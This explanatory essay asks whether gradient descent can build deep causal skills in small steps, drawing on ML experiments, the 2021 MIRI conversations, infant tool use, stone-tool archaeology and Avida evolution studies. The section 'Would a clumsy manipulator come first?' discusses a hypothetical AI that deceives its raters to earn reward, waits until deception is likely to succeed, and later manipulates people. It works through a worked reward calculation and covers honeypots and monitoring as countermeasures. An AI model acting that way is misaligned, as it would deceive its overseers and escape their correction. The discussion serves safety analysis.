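# Can gradient descent build deep causal understanding in small steps?

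## Gradient descent, and what makes a learned pattern deep or shallow

Gradient descent trains nearly all modern neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights, which give useless outputs, then repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the current error. The rules that the finished network follows accumulate over a very large number of these small corrections, rather than being written by a programmer.

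Researchers disagree about what gradient descent can learn. Planning ahead, or working out what causes what, seems to need several parts working together, and each may be of little use without the others. If every correction has to reduce the error immediately, it is not obvious how the parts would develop and combine. The answer affects how much warning people can expect before an AI system gains a new ability, since an ability that grows in small useful steps should show up in tests before it is complete.

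### One update in numbers

Training needs a single number for how wrong the network currently is. That number is the loss, and lower is better. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone rose slightly. An update multiplies every slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight:

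new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and its output is *a* × *b*. The correct answer is 6, and the loss is the squared error, (*ab* − 6)². With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope for *a* is 2(*ab* − 6)*b* = −16, and the slope for *b* is 2(*ab* − 6)*a* = −8. Both are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.01, one gradient descent update moves *a* to 1.16 and *b* to 2.08. The output rises to 2.41 and the loss falls to about 12.9. Further updates bring the output close to 6.

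The learning rate has to be small because a slope is a good approximation of how the loss changes only near the point where it was calculated. With a learning rate of 0.5, the same two slopes would move *a* to 9 and *b* to 6, and the loss would jump from 16 to 2,304.

Training a language model uses the same arithmetic with billions of weights. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the word or word fragment that comes next in a text. Each update uses a small random batch of text, which makes the steps noisy.

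### Why the method is local

When both weights are 0, the output is 0, the loss is 36, and both slopes are zero, because each slope contains the other weight as a factor. Raising *a* alone to 1, or even to 100, leaves the output at 0. Raising both weights to 1 would cut the loss to 25, but each entry in the gradient measures only the effect of a small change in one weight, so the update is zero. Gradient descent is called local because it uses only the slope at the current weights and no information about the loss further away.

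The point where both weights are 0 is a saddle point. The loss surface is level there, but the loss falls if both weights increase together and rises above 36 if one increases while the other decreases.

Random starting weights almost never land exactly on such a point, and near it the push is weak but not zero. If both weights start at 0.01 and the learning rate is again 0.01, the first twenty updates lower the loss only from 36 to 35.9, a slow stretch called a plateau. The loss is about 27 after forty updates and below 0.1 after sixty. So half-built combinations do get some push, and it grows as the parts grow.

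The problem gets much worse with more parts. If the output were the product of five weights, each at 0.01, the slope for each would be a million times smaller than in the two-weight case. Much of the disagreement about deep abilities is about whether they resemble that five-weight product, or whether their parts are useful separately, so that gradient descent strengthens them from the beginning.

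Real networks can show something like the two-weight plateau. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), networks that start from small weights pass through a sequence of saddle points, and their loss alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) cautions that this pattern applies most directly to early training and simple settings. In larger networks, noisy effects involving many weights at once are mixed in with this pattern or replace it.

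Locality can also cause trouble without saddle points. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026) agrees with earlier studies that saddle points are abundant and may be an important obstacle. But in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) examined several simple problems that defeat or badly slow gradient descent, and they did not attribute the difficulty to saddle points. In one family of problems, the slope was nearly the same whichever of many possible targets was the right one, so following it did not help find that target. They described deep learning's reliance on local properties of the loss, when the objective is global, as one of its main deficiencies.

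### Shallow and deep patterns

Researchers who look inside trained networks describe what they find as features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this number is even", that some pattern of activity in the network tracks. A circuit is a group of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation.

A shallow pattern is a rule that works on cases like those in training and fails on cases slightly outside them. A deep pattern is a reusable internal procedure that goes on working there. Multiplication shows the difference. One network might store the fact that 27 × 18 = 486 along with thousands of other products. Another might work the answer out:

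- ones column: 7 × 8 = 56, so write 6 and carry 5;
- tens column: 2 × 8 + 7 × 1 = 23, plus the carried 5 makes 28, so write 8 and carry 2;
- hundreds column: 2 × 1 = 2, plus the carried 2 makes 4.

The two networks give the same answers to the stored problems, but only the second can work out a product missing from the table, because it uses the same procedure for every problem.

That suggests testing a system on an example mildly outside its training data to see whether it fails, an idea the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed in September 2021. Yudkowsky gave the example of a model that can predict the answer to "27 * 18" but not the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. He immediately added that, judging by Codex, a code-writing model of the time, those two abilities seemed rather close together.

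Actual networks can fall between the table and the procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) analyzed the arithmetic circuits of four language models and found a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, one unit activates because the result is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every answer in that range. Other units respond to other properties of the numbers, and the correct answer, 158, ends up with the highest total score. Such heuristics handle far more problems than a table does, but they fail on some that column arithmetic would get right. Depth is therefore better treated as a matter of degree.

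Failures on the test also need careful interpretation, because a system can fail on harder cases and still have the right procedure. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models released up to 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Accuracy dropped as the numbers grew. Newer models have replaced these, so the scores are weak evidence about today's limits. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because the software that prepares its input cuts long numbers into groups of three digits. That pattern looks shallow, because the grouping has nothing to do with addition.

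Mistakes in carrying, by contrast, were largely consistent with a fixed small chance *p* of a slip at each borderline carry (a column that sums to 9 or 10). The chance of getting through *n* such carries without a slip is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 1%, that is about 90% for ten carries and 61% for fifty. A person who knows long addition but is a little careless would produce the same curve.

### What "causal" adds

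Suppose that in a record of 100 days, the barometer fell on 50 days, and a storm followed on 40 of them. There were 5 storms on the other 50 days. A system trained on this record can learn that a falling barometer means an 80% chance of a storm, which is correct as a prediction from observation. But if somebody turns the needle down by hand, the chance of a storm is still 45%, the rate over all 100 days, because the needle does not affect the weather. Air pressure affects both the needle and the weather.

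A system that has learned a causal pattern can correctly predict both what to expect when it observes something and what would happen if it changed that thing. A deep causal pattern is a reusable internal procedure that tracks what causes what, so it works in cases unlike those in training. Planning depends on deep causal patterns because a planner has to compare the results of actions that nobody has taken yet. Yudkowsky made a related distinction in his conversation with Ngo, saying that analysing data that a system had no part in producing is structurally simpler than designing experiments, which requires searching for set-ups with particular causal consequences.

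Arithmetic is convenient for testing depth, but it tests causal understanding poorly because in a multiplication problem it makes no difference whether you observe a 7 or put it there yourself. Even if a network has learned to multiply properly, we can't tell from that whether it could handle the barometer example, where the difference matters.

### Represent, reach, reward

Arguments about what neural networks can learn often mix up three questions. The first is whether the network can represent the pattern, meaning that some setting of its weights would carry it out. The second is whether training can reach that setting from an ordinary random start in a reasonable time. The third is whether the pattern lowers the loss on the training data by more than a simpler rule would.

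An experiment on multiplication separates the first two. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to multiply two four-digit numbers. Networks trained only on problems and answers got less than 1% of products right. They then trained a network of the same design on examples with the intermediate steps written out, removing a few steps at each pass until only the problem and answer remained. That network got 100% right, so the design could represent the procedure. The data also rewarded the procedure, because nearly all the loss remaining after ordinary training came from digits that the procedure would have got right.

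The ordinary network still did not learn to produce the whole answer. It quickly learned the last two digits and the leading one, later learned the hundreds digit, and never learned the four in between, which depend on many pairs of digits. Bai and colleagues conclude that it was stuck in a local optimum, a set of weights that no small change improves, even though much better weights exist. A larger network, with 12 layers instead of 2, failed in the same way.

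Multiplication is within reach of gradient descent. Bai and colleagues themselves cite a model with two billion weights that levelled off at 95%. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to how researchers present the problem, and reports that a model with 321 weights is enough when the digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid instead of a line.

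Starting weights also affect what a network can learn. In a parity puzzle, the task is to tell whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd or even. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that a network able to express every version of this puzzle made no progress at around 30 inputs. However, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that carefully constructed starting weights can make such puzzles learnable. A claim that training cannot reach a solution therefore always applies to a particular network, input format, training scheme and starting point.

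In the barometer example, if nobody touched the needle during the 100 days, the rule "falling barometer, storm likely" predicts the record as well as a causal account based on the barometer alone would, so the loss does not reward learning the causal account instead. If the record also included days when people tampered with the needle, and marked those days, the causal account would predict better than the rule. A bigger network or more days without tampering would not create that advantage.

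### The 2021 discussions

The dispute took its present form in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series of chatroom discussions published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The discussions began with the different question of how hard it will be to make very capable AI systems do what people intend. Ngo thought that AI might become good enough at science to help with this problem before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky, who works at MIRI, replied that such work draws on deep problem-solving patterns that would also apply to many other problems. He described GPT-3, then a leading language model, as an interaction between many memorised shallow patterns.

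This raised the question of how training gets from shallow patterns to deep ones. Ngo suggested that a system can reason about its causal impact on the world to a small degree. When he and Yudkowsky resumed in October, Yudkowsky expected thresholds as well as smooth stretches. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, put the contrast most directly in the email that opens his November exchange with Yudkowsky. Shah expected heuristics to become less shallow gradually, and he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change, though he agreed that plans with large effects on the world need deep reasoning and that people will eventually build systems capable of it.

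There are three main views of that route. The incremental view is that gradient descent reaches deep patterns through a sequence of simpler skills, each of which lowers the error when it appears. The lottery-ticket view is that training mainly finds and strengthens small subnetworks that happened to be promising at the start. The threshold view is that some deep abilities lower the error only when they are nearly complete, so they appear abruptly, by another route, or not at all.

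## The incremental view: deep skills grow out of shallow ones

In a September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that the ability to reason about affecting the world to reach a goal is "something that you can have a little bit of". How much of it a system develops might depend on its training data. The incremental view builds on this idea. If causal reasoning comes in degrees, and each extra degree is useful, small corrections can build it up.

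Ngo gave examples of what he meant by degrees. Modelling the real world ranges from physics equations that are barely distinguishable from mathematics problems to what people do as they move around in physical bodies. Doing good science requires much less influence on the world than running a company. He also imagined an AI system trained on experiments lasting hours or days. It might be excellent at finding patterns in the data over that period but forget what it was doing after a week, because long-term memory is a separate skill that its training never rewarded.

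Yudkowsky answered that the amount of causal reasoning mattered less than the "underlying facilities" needed to do any of it. He said that asking the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine is not much different from asking for a huge number of them. He also gave an example of a system outgrowing the limits of its training. As he remembered it, a language model called Transformer-XL handled stretches of about 4,000 tokens (words or word fragments) after training on stretches of about 380.

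In his email that November, Shah described the progress he expected: "the heuristics get less and less shallow in a gradual / smooth / continuous manner". He thought this would eventually produce what Yudkowsky calls consequentialist plans, which a system picks because of their expected results.

A week later, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed whether text alone could take a system that far, taking as their example a hypothetical successor to GPT-3 that they called GPT-5 (not the model OpenAI released under that name in 2025). Yudkowsky did not think there was "an incremental pathway there for gradient descent to follow", though he thought humans had followed one. In his view, people playing with Lego, their ancestors chipping flint handaxes, and mammals practising spatial reasoning were all part of the route to investigating causes and engineering things. Human text contains the results of that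 route, but a system that learns only from text doesn't get the practice.

Shah thought such a system would reach the deep patterns eventually, though other kinds of system would probably get there first. When Yudkowsky asked what the deep pattern would consist of, Shah suggested a belief that there is a universe "out there", that much of the text makes true or false claims about it, and that some claims can be used to work out others, including claims about which actions best serve a goal. Yudkowsky replied, with some irony, that there must then have been a trail of "successively more complicated gears" for training to follow. Shah thought GPT-3 was already enough evidence that such a trail existed. Yudkowsky was not convinced, because a network with 175 billion weights might have contained something close to GPT-3's abilities before training began.

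GPT-3 is weak evidence on whether deep skills grow out of shallow ones. We know that gradient descent produced its abilities, but not how they developed. Finding out requires looking at the network at many moments during training.

### The argument as premises

Neither Ngo nor Shah set the argument out formally. In premises, it looks like this:

1. Each update has to reduce the current error.
2. On broad training data, a partly working version of a deep skill reduces the error, and a slightly better version reduces it more.
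3. Training builds later skills partly out of circuits that it built for earlier ones.
4. Therefore a series of small, useful changes leads from a random network to the deep skill.

The first premise follows from the locality of gradient descent, though it holds only on average because updates are noisy. It rules out any long path through worse networks, but it doesn't show that a workable path exists.

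An example makes the second premise easier to check. Suppose a network learns from records of a text adventure game, in which players type commands and read what happens. When a player types "open the door", the door opens 80% of the time, and otherwise it is locked and the player has no key. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to what happened. A network that always gives opening a probability of 80% has an average loss of 0.500.

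Now suppose the network develops an internal signal for whether this particular door will open. The table gives the average loss if the signal is equally reliable for both kinds of door and the network uses it optimally.

| How often the signal is right | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin flip) | 0.500 |
| 60% | 0.487 |
| 70% | 0.447 |
| 90% | 0.252 |
| 100% | 0 |

Every improvement lowers the loss, so a partly working signal is useful, as the premise requires. But the first improvement lowers it the least. Going from 50% to 60% reduces the loss by about 0.013, and going from 60% to 70% reduces it by about 0.040. When a signal is weak, doubling its advantage over a coin flip roughly quadruples how much it reduces the loss. So even when partial competence helps, progress can start very slowly, as it did on the two-weight plateau.

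The third premise is that training can reuse circuits it has already built. A circuit that tracks what the player is carrying helps to predict what happens at a locked door, and also helps with "light the lamp" and "unlock the chest". If training can connect the existing circuit to new predictions, it doesn't have to start again from the top of the table each time. Yudkowsky himself gave a reason to expect some reuse. Difficult problems often contain many subproblems, and he thought that many kinds of search would find overlapping patterns that help with all of them before finding a separate solution to each. Reuse is not guaranteed, though. In the arithmetic circuits that Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues analyzed, training had accumulated many heuristics without turning them into a general procedure.

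The argument depends most on the second premise. Without reuse, the path would be longer and slower, but a single stage where a small improvement gains nothing could block it altogether. In a parity puzzle, for example, someone who knows all but one of the relevant bits can still do no better than guess. Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed most directly about this premise, since "a little bit" of causal reasoning can only help if a system can have a little without first having all the machinery.

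Even if all three premises are true, they show only that a path exists. Training might not take it if another change, such as memorising one more shallow rule, reduces the error faster. For an AI system that designs tiny machines, Ngo suggested comparing the extra reward it would get from starting to model humans with the extra reward from getting better at engineering. Yudkowsky objected that making handaxes and outwitting rivals helped our ancestors to reproduce, and that the same genes later turned out to be good for building nuclear power stations. If he is right, reuse can also produce abilities that training never rewarded, and comparing immediate rewards would fail to predict them.

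### A possible path from prediction to planning

The same game can illustrate a hypothetical path for a network from predicting what follows an action to choosing actions by their predicted results.

At first, the network learns which words tend to follow which commands. After "open the door" it predicts "The door opens", because that is the usual reply. Next it learns to track the situation, starting with whether the player has picked up a key. Each fact it learns to track improves some predictions, as in the table.

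The network can then use this tracking to predict further ahead. Some records describe several actions at once, such as taking a key, going north and opening a door, and then describe the room behind it. To predict the description, the network has to update its picture of the situation once for each action. Later layers can do this with copies of the circuit that handles one action. Getting only two of the three updates right still narrows down the possible rooms, so even partial success improves the prediction.

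The records also contain the players' commands, which the network has to predict. Simple habits predict many of them, since players standing next to a key usually take it. Habits help less when a player has just found a locked door and the key is in an unfamiliar part of the map. The network then predicts better if it can work out which command would bring the player closer to the key. To do this, it uses the predicted results of commands to guess what somebody else will do.

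Finally, developers let the network play the game and reward it for finding treasure. It starts with habits copied from good players. Suppose the circuits that predict results also slightly influence which command it chooses. When its habits don't clearly favor one command, this influence leads to treasure slightly more often than chance, so training strengthens it. Eventually the network compares the likely results of several commands and chooses the best.

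Playing the game also gives the network a kind of evidence that the barometer record lacked. Perhaps players who polished their lamps usually found the treasure, but only because experienced players did both. By choosing for itself whether to polish the lamp, the network can learn that polishing makes no difference.

Yudkowsky's description of a cat suggests what a halfway stage might be like. He called it "a baby consequentialist" because it catches mice in many different circumstances. When it misses a mouse, many small parts of its brain adjust, so that its later responses all push towards catching one, even if no part of its brain is comparing plans at that moment.

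The last stage, from good habits to comparing results, is the easiest to doubt. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that training will not favour networks that search internally through possible actions, because searching uses computation and memory inefficiently. A network that does a fixed amount of computation for each output may use it better by going straight from the situation to an action. Shah expected researchers to find ways for networks to spend more computation on harder problems, as language models now do when they write out long reasoning before they answer.

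On the other side, Gillen argues in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* that useful superhuman ability requires some model of why actions lead to particular outcomes, because a system without one can't overcome new obstacles. The two arguments are compatible if which one applies depends on the training data. A network can do well by memorising good moves if every game uses the same few maps, but when each game has a new map, those moves often fail and comparing results becomes worthwhile. The incremental view therefore depends on training that keeps presenting new obstacles, at a difficulty where imperfect planning still works better than memorised moves.

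Gradual learning can still lead to a sudden change in behaviour. In his discussion with Shah, Yudkowsky imagined a system that learns to plan around Goombas, the simple enemies in *Super Mario Bros.*, then around human opponents in *StarCraft*, and then around the people it deals with in the real world. He called the later planning a "direct outgrowth" of the earlier kind. But in the same scenario, the system starts trying to manipulate people once its planning abilities cross a threshold.

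### Would a clumsy manipulator come first?

If dangerous skills develop gradually, developers might be able to catch them early. A commenter made a similar argument on a 2022 post by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Cotra considered a powerful neural network, which she named Alex, that learns many difficult tasks from human feedback. She worried that Alex would learn to play "the training game", which means doing whatever earns the most reward, including deceiving the people who rate its work.

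In the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra noted that anyone who expects a powerful model not to do this is in effect claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent is "consistently suboptimal". She wanted researchers to make many successful predictions of that kind before she relied on one.

The commenter proposed that gradient descent can get stuck in a local optimum. If ability varies continuously with the weights, a network that can fool careless raters should appear before one that can fool careful raters. The commenter called the first network an "incompetent manipulator". Developers could penalise it by using careful raters at random, or by setting up honeypots, which are staged opportunities to cheat. If clumsy manipulation earns too little reward, training will never pass through that stage to reach skilled manipulation.

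An example with invented numbers shows how the barrier works. Suppose a successful lie gains 1 extra point and a lie that a rater catches loses 30. Careful raters check 5% of answers, and careless raters check the rest. A clumsy liar fools every careless rater and no careful one, so it succeeds 95% of the time and loses an average of 0.55 points per lie. A better liar also fools half of the careful raters, so it succeeds 97.5% of the time and gains an average of 0.225 points per lie. Lying well therefore scores higher than honesty, but a network that starts out honest would first have to lie badly, and each update pushes it away from doing so.

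The effect of training on lying depends on whether lying slightly more often would raise or lower the current network's reward. The commenter's condition was instead that the incompetent manipulator should earn less reward than a random network. That is a poor comparison, because a network that tells clumsy lies but also writes working software may earn far more than a random one.

One reply to the comment questioned how reassuring continuity is, since a continuous change can still be extremely steep. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes the same distinction for AI progress as a whole, which could be very fast without being discontinuous. Suppose a model's success rate on a task follows an S-shaped curve and takes about 440 updates to rise from 10% to 90%. No single update adds more than about a quarter of a percentage point, but if developers test the model every 1,000 updates,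 the whole clumsy stage could fall between two tests.

Such a stage can be short. *The Problem* recounts that AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about Go to playing it clumsily to playing far better than any human.

A steep rise is more of a problem for occasional tests than for penalties that are part of training, because those penalties affect every update. But a very steep rise narrows the range of weights in which lying is unprofitable, and a large or noisy update could jump across that range. The reply also raised the problem that a system with memory can learn a great deal between updates. Its ability to manipulate people might then grow while its weights stay the same, and continuity in the weights would give no warning. The next commenter conceded that nobody should stake the future on continuity, but would still be very surprised if a single update greatly increased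 ability.

Another objection distinguishes what a system can do from what it does. In this scenario, Alex develops a rough model of itself and its surroundings, and a general method for planning how to earn reward. It learns about human psychology because this helps with harmless tasks, such as correcting people's misunderstandings of science. Sometimes it considers deceiving its raters, but it correctly judges that it isn't yet good enough at deception and that the risk of a penalty is too high. Later, when its chances are better, it deceives them successfully.

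In the example with the 5% of careful checks, a lie is worth telling only if it succeeds more than 30 times out of 31, or about 97% of the time. A system that can estimate its chances of success would stay honest at 95% and start lying at 97.5%. It would never go through a period of clumsy lying for training to penalize. The premise about reuse makes this possible, since Alex gets the skills it needs for deception from tasks that training rightly rewards.

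This objection holds only if Alex is trying to earn reward, as the person who raised it acknowledged. It isn't clear that training would produce that goal.

Gradient descent might also remove the hidden planning before Alex acts on it. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* quotes an argument that training would make secret plotting less likely, because the circuitry behind the plot could do something more useful. That is plausible if the plotting has its own circuitry, but there may be little for training to remove if Alex plans a deception with the same circuits it uses for all its other planning.

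The person who described the Alex scenario thought the best time to intervene would be while Alex is still considering deception and rejecting it as too risky. At that stage its answers look the same as an honest system's, so developers would need to examine how it reaches them, either by supervising its reasoning or by studying the network's internal activity.

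## How tool use and spatial reasoning develop in children, evolution and trained agents

Yudkowsky's examples of Lego, handaxes and spatial reasoning also support the incremental view, because each seems to involve a simple skill that was useful on its own and later became part of something deeper.

Psychologists, archaeologists and computer scientists have tested parts of this story. Their results help to show whether the simple skills led to the complex ones, and whether gradient descent has what made this possible.

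### From banging to planned grips

Infants begin banging objects at around six months, well before they use hammers. Lockman (2000) argued in *A Perception–Action Perspective on Tool Use Development* that tool use grows gradually out of the ways infants explore objects. Many psychologists had instead explained tool use by insight, holding that children start using tools once they become able to think about means and ends.

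In one of Lockman's examples, infants between 6 and 10 months old handled cubes that were half wood and half sponge. They turned a single cube so that the wooden side hit the table, which made a noise. When they banged two cubes together, they did not line up the wooden sides. He thinks lining them up is harder because both objects can move and turn, so the child has to position one relative to the other, as tool users must. In another study, infants as young as 8 months held a hammer-like object by its handle and were more likely to bang it when the head was hard than when it was soft.

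Kahrs, Jung and Lockman (2013), in *Motor Origins of Tool Use*, measured how banging changes with age. They used reflective markers to track the movements of 20 infants aged 6 to 15 months as they banged a small cube on a handle. At 7 months, the hand travelled about 35 centimetres per strike along a roundabout path. At 13 months, it travelled about 16.5 centimetres, almost straight up and down, and the strikes were more consistent. The older infants had much of the control that hammering requires, although children of that age rarely use hammers.

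Banging is a good candidate for an intermediate skill because it has its own rewards, such as noise. The evidence that it also makes hammering easier to learn is weaker. Kahrs and colleagues compared younger infants with older ones instead of following the same infants over time, and they gave the infants no target to hit.

In *The development of problem solving in young children*, Keen (2011) recommends studying tool use to learn how children under three solve problems, because their hand movements reveal their plans and their errors are as informative as their successes. For *The Beginnings of Tool Use by Infants and Toddlers*, McCarty, Clifton and Collard (2001) offered children aged 9, 14, 19 and 24 months a spoon, a hairbrush, a toy hammer and a magnet. The handle pointed left on one trial and right on the next. To grip the tool efficiently both times, with the thumb towards its head,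 a child had to plan before touching it.

In an earlier experiment with spoons, the same researchers found that nine-month-olds usually reached with their preferred hand whichever way the handle pointed, and sometimes put the handle in their mouths. Children of 14 months often corrected an awkward grip before the spoon reached their mouths. By 19 months, they usually chose the better hand from the start. A late correction still gets the food into the mouth, so even partly working planning is useful. The skill was narrow at first. Lockman notes that young children chose a suitable grip more often when feeding themselves than when feeding somebody else.

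Rake use appears to develop less gradually. *The emergence of use of a rake-like tool* (Fagard, Rat-Fischer and O'Regan, 2014) followed five infants from 12 to 20 months, placing a toy out of reach and a rake within reach. At around 12 months, some infants got the toy when the rake was already touching it. When there was a gap between the two, the infants spent the following months looking at the toy, playing with the rake, or touching one with the other without trying to pull the toy closer. Between 16 and 20 months, they fairly suddenly began to use the rake on purpose. At the same stage, they started to learn from failures and demonstrations.

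Five infants are too few to show how typical this is. But if the months of play contributed to the later success, the infants learned something useful while they were not getting the toy. They could do this because they found the rake interesting. A learner rewarded only for getting the toy would have had much less reason to keep handling the rake.

### How crawling changes spatial search

Learning to move around seems to help infants find hidden things. *Travel Broadens the Mind* (Campos et al., 2000) reviews the evidence. In one study it discusses, Kermoian and Campos hid toys from infants aged about eight and a half months. Infants who crawled on their hands and knees solved harder versions of the task than infants who could not yet crawl. So did infants who could not crawl but had moved around in baby walkers.

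Early crawlers might be more mature in general, but that would not explain why non-crawlers with walkers also did well. Parents decided who used a walker, though, so the families may have differed in other ways. Infants whose spinal conditions delayed crawling provide another check, because their searching improved after they began to crawl.

An infant who stays in one place can find a toy by remembering that it is "on my left". After the infant crawls to the other side of the room, the toy is on the right and this rule fails. A rule that uses landmarks or keeps track of the infant's own movement still works. Crawling is immediately useful because it gets the infant to interesting things, and it also gives the infant experiences that a shallow rule about space can't handle.

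### What stone tools record

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps in making ancient stone tools to find out when human ancestors started to depend on cumulative culture, in which each generation learns techniques from the last and improves them. They estimated a baseline for how complicated a technique could get without it from the tools of other primates, the work of inexperienced human toolmakers, and flakes struck at random. *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (ASU News, 2024) gives this baseline as 1 to 6 steps and is also the source of the ranges for the two later periods below. The range for the earliest tools comes from Courthouse News (2024).

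| Years ago | Steps in a toolmaking sequence |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 1.8 million | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4 to 7 |
| after 600,000 | 5 to 18 |

The longest sequences grew by about three steps over the first 2.7 million years and by eleven in the last 600,000. Paige and Perreault conclude that human ancestors were probably relying on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. The date is less certain than the general pattern. In an earlier version of the analysis, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (2022), Paige compared 1,197 groups of artifacts and dated this reliance to about 2 million years ago. He also warned that dating errors and the large number of recent sites could affect the apparent timing of any later speed-up.

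A technique can develop incrementally even if some of its steps are useless alone. In the Levallois technique, a toolmaker first shapes a piece of flint into something like a tortoise shell, then strikes off one flake of a chosen size. Much of the shaping is useful only once that flake comes off. The incremental view concerns how one technique develops into the next, though, and a group can go from a working four-step technique to a working five-step one. The archaeological record is compatible with such a path, but it does not show that each new step was worthwhile when somebody first added it, because archaeologists cannot observe the failures and half-successes in between.

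### Teaching people to make handaxes

*Understanding stone tool-making skill acquisition* (Pargeter, Khreisheh and Stout, 2019) examines how a person learns a technique that others have already worked out. The researchers trained 17 beginners to make handaxes like those from Boxgrove, an English site about 500,000 years old. Khreisheh, an experienced toolmaker, attended every session and could explain, demonstrate and correct as she liked. The researchers tested the trainees before training and about every ten hours during it, and scored their skill using measurements of each handaxe, such as its symmetry and how much of its surface the trainee had flaked.

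Scores rose quickly over the first 30 hours and more slowly after that. By extending each trainee's curve, the researchers estimated that the median trainee would need 225 hours to reach the top score, with a range of 121 to 441 hours. Those estimates go well beyond the data, since training ended at about 90 hours, and six people had left before the last test. But even the best-supported part of the curve shows that trainees still need a lot of practice after a teacher has shown them every step. Half-trained people already made better handaxes than beginners.

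Stout (2016), in *Tales of a Stone Age Neuroscientist*, needed about 300 hours to match the skill of the Boxgrove toolmakers. In his view, it is easy to know what shape you want but hard to produce it. Each blow has to land within a few millimetres, the toolmaker cannot correct it in mid-swing, and a mistake removes stone permanently.

In *Stone tool shaping without direct cultural transmission*, Ferar, Moos and colleagues (2026) separated those two parts of the skill. Beginners traced on the stone each piece they wanted an expert to remove. The expert had not seen the target shape, and she struck only if she was at least 90% sure she could remove the piece with one blow. Nobody had shown the beginners how to plan the removals, but some still produced handaxe shapes, as three specialists confirmed.

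These beginners were modern adults who could inspect a finished target and have an expert do the knapping for them, so they had far more help than the first handaxe makers. But the experiment still weakens the claim that people can learn to plan a handaxe only by copying someone who already knows how. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, another experimental paper, makes a similar point about the simplest flaking. Culture probably mattered most for the longest sequences, because without it one person would have had to discover many steps in a lifetime.

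### Evolution with and without useful halfway stages

Archaeologists cannot rerun the Stone Age with the halfway stages removed, but Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) ran a similar experiment in software in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. They used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. Programs that compute certain logic functions get more of it, so they reproduce faster.

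The hardest function, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The programs' only logic operation is "not and", and computing EQU requires using it at least five times, in coordination with many other instructions. A program that gets 31 of the 32 bits right receives no reward.

The ancestor could copy itself but could compute none of the functions. The researchers varied which functions earned a reward:

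| Rewarded functions | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more variants, about 21 million on average compared with 12 million in the first row. EQU may still be reachable without simpler rewards, because if each population had a 5% chance of success, all fifty would still fail about 8% of the time. But the chance must be far below the 46% in the first row. The middle row shows that no particular simpler function was necessary, since evolution could still reach EQU with a stage missing as long as others remained.

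In one population that the researchers traced in detail, the first program to compute EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions. This is direct evidence of reuse, the third premise of the incremental argument. The fact that the finished program breaks easily doesn't show that a half-built version would have been worthless, since most of the instructions EQU needed had been doing other jobs.

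In Avida, no single mutation could give the ancestor even the simplest function, so evolution had to cross small gaps where nothing improved. It crossed these gaps but not the large one to EQU. A workable path therefore does not need a reward at every step, as long as the unrewarded stretches are short enough for the search method to cross.

How short depends on the method, and a path that works for evolution may not work for gradient descent, or vice versa. In the population that the researchers traced, the mutation just before EQU had cut the program's rate of reproduction by more than half. When they reversed it, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a harmful mutation immediately before EQU appeared. A large population can keep a few weakened programs long enough for one of them to gain a useful mutation. Gradient descent normally improves a single network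 and has no such reserve, although noisy updates sometimes make the loss worse for a while. But it computes a useful direction for every weight at once, while evolution tries mutations blindly.

### Opponents that keep improving

Lenski and colleagues designed a reward scheme that gave larger rewards for harder functions. In a later Avida experiment, *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) used parasites instead of larger rewards for harder functions. A parasite could infect a host program only if both computed at least one of the same functions, and it then took 80% of the host's processing time. Hosts could escape by switching to a function that the parasites did not have.

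EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. Many parasites kept the ability to infect earlier kinds of host, so returning to an old, simple function offered little protection. Hosts had to evolve new functions instead, and the ones left were usually more complex.

Zaman and colleagues then tested whether the parasites had to respond to the hosts. In one version, they froze the mix of parasites halfway through the original run. In another, they replayed the changes in the parasite population from an earlier run, so the parasites changed over time but did not react to the new hosts. In both versions, hosts became more complex than they did without parasites, but clearly less complex than with parasites that evolved alongside them.

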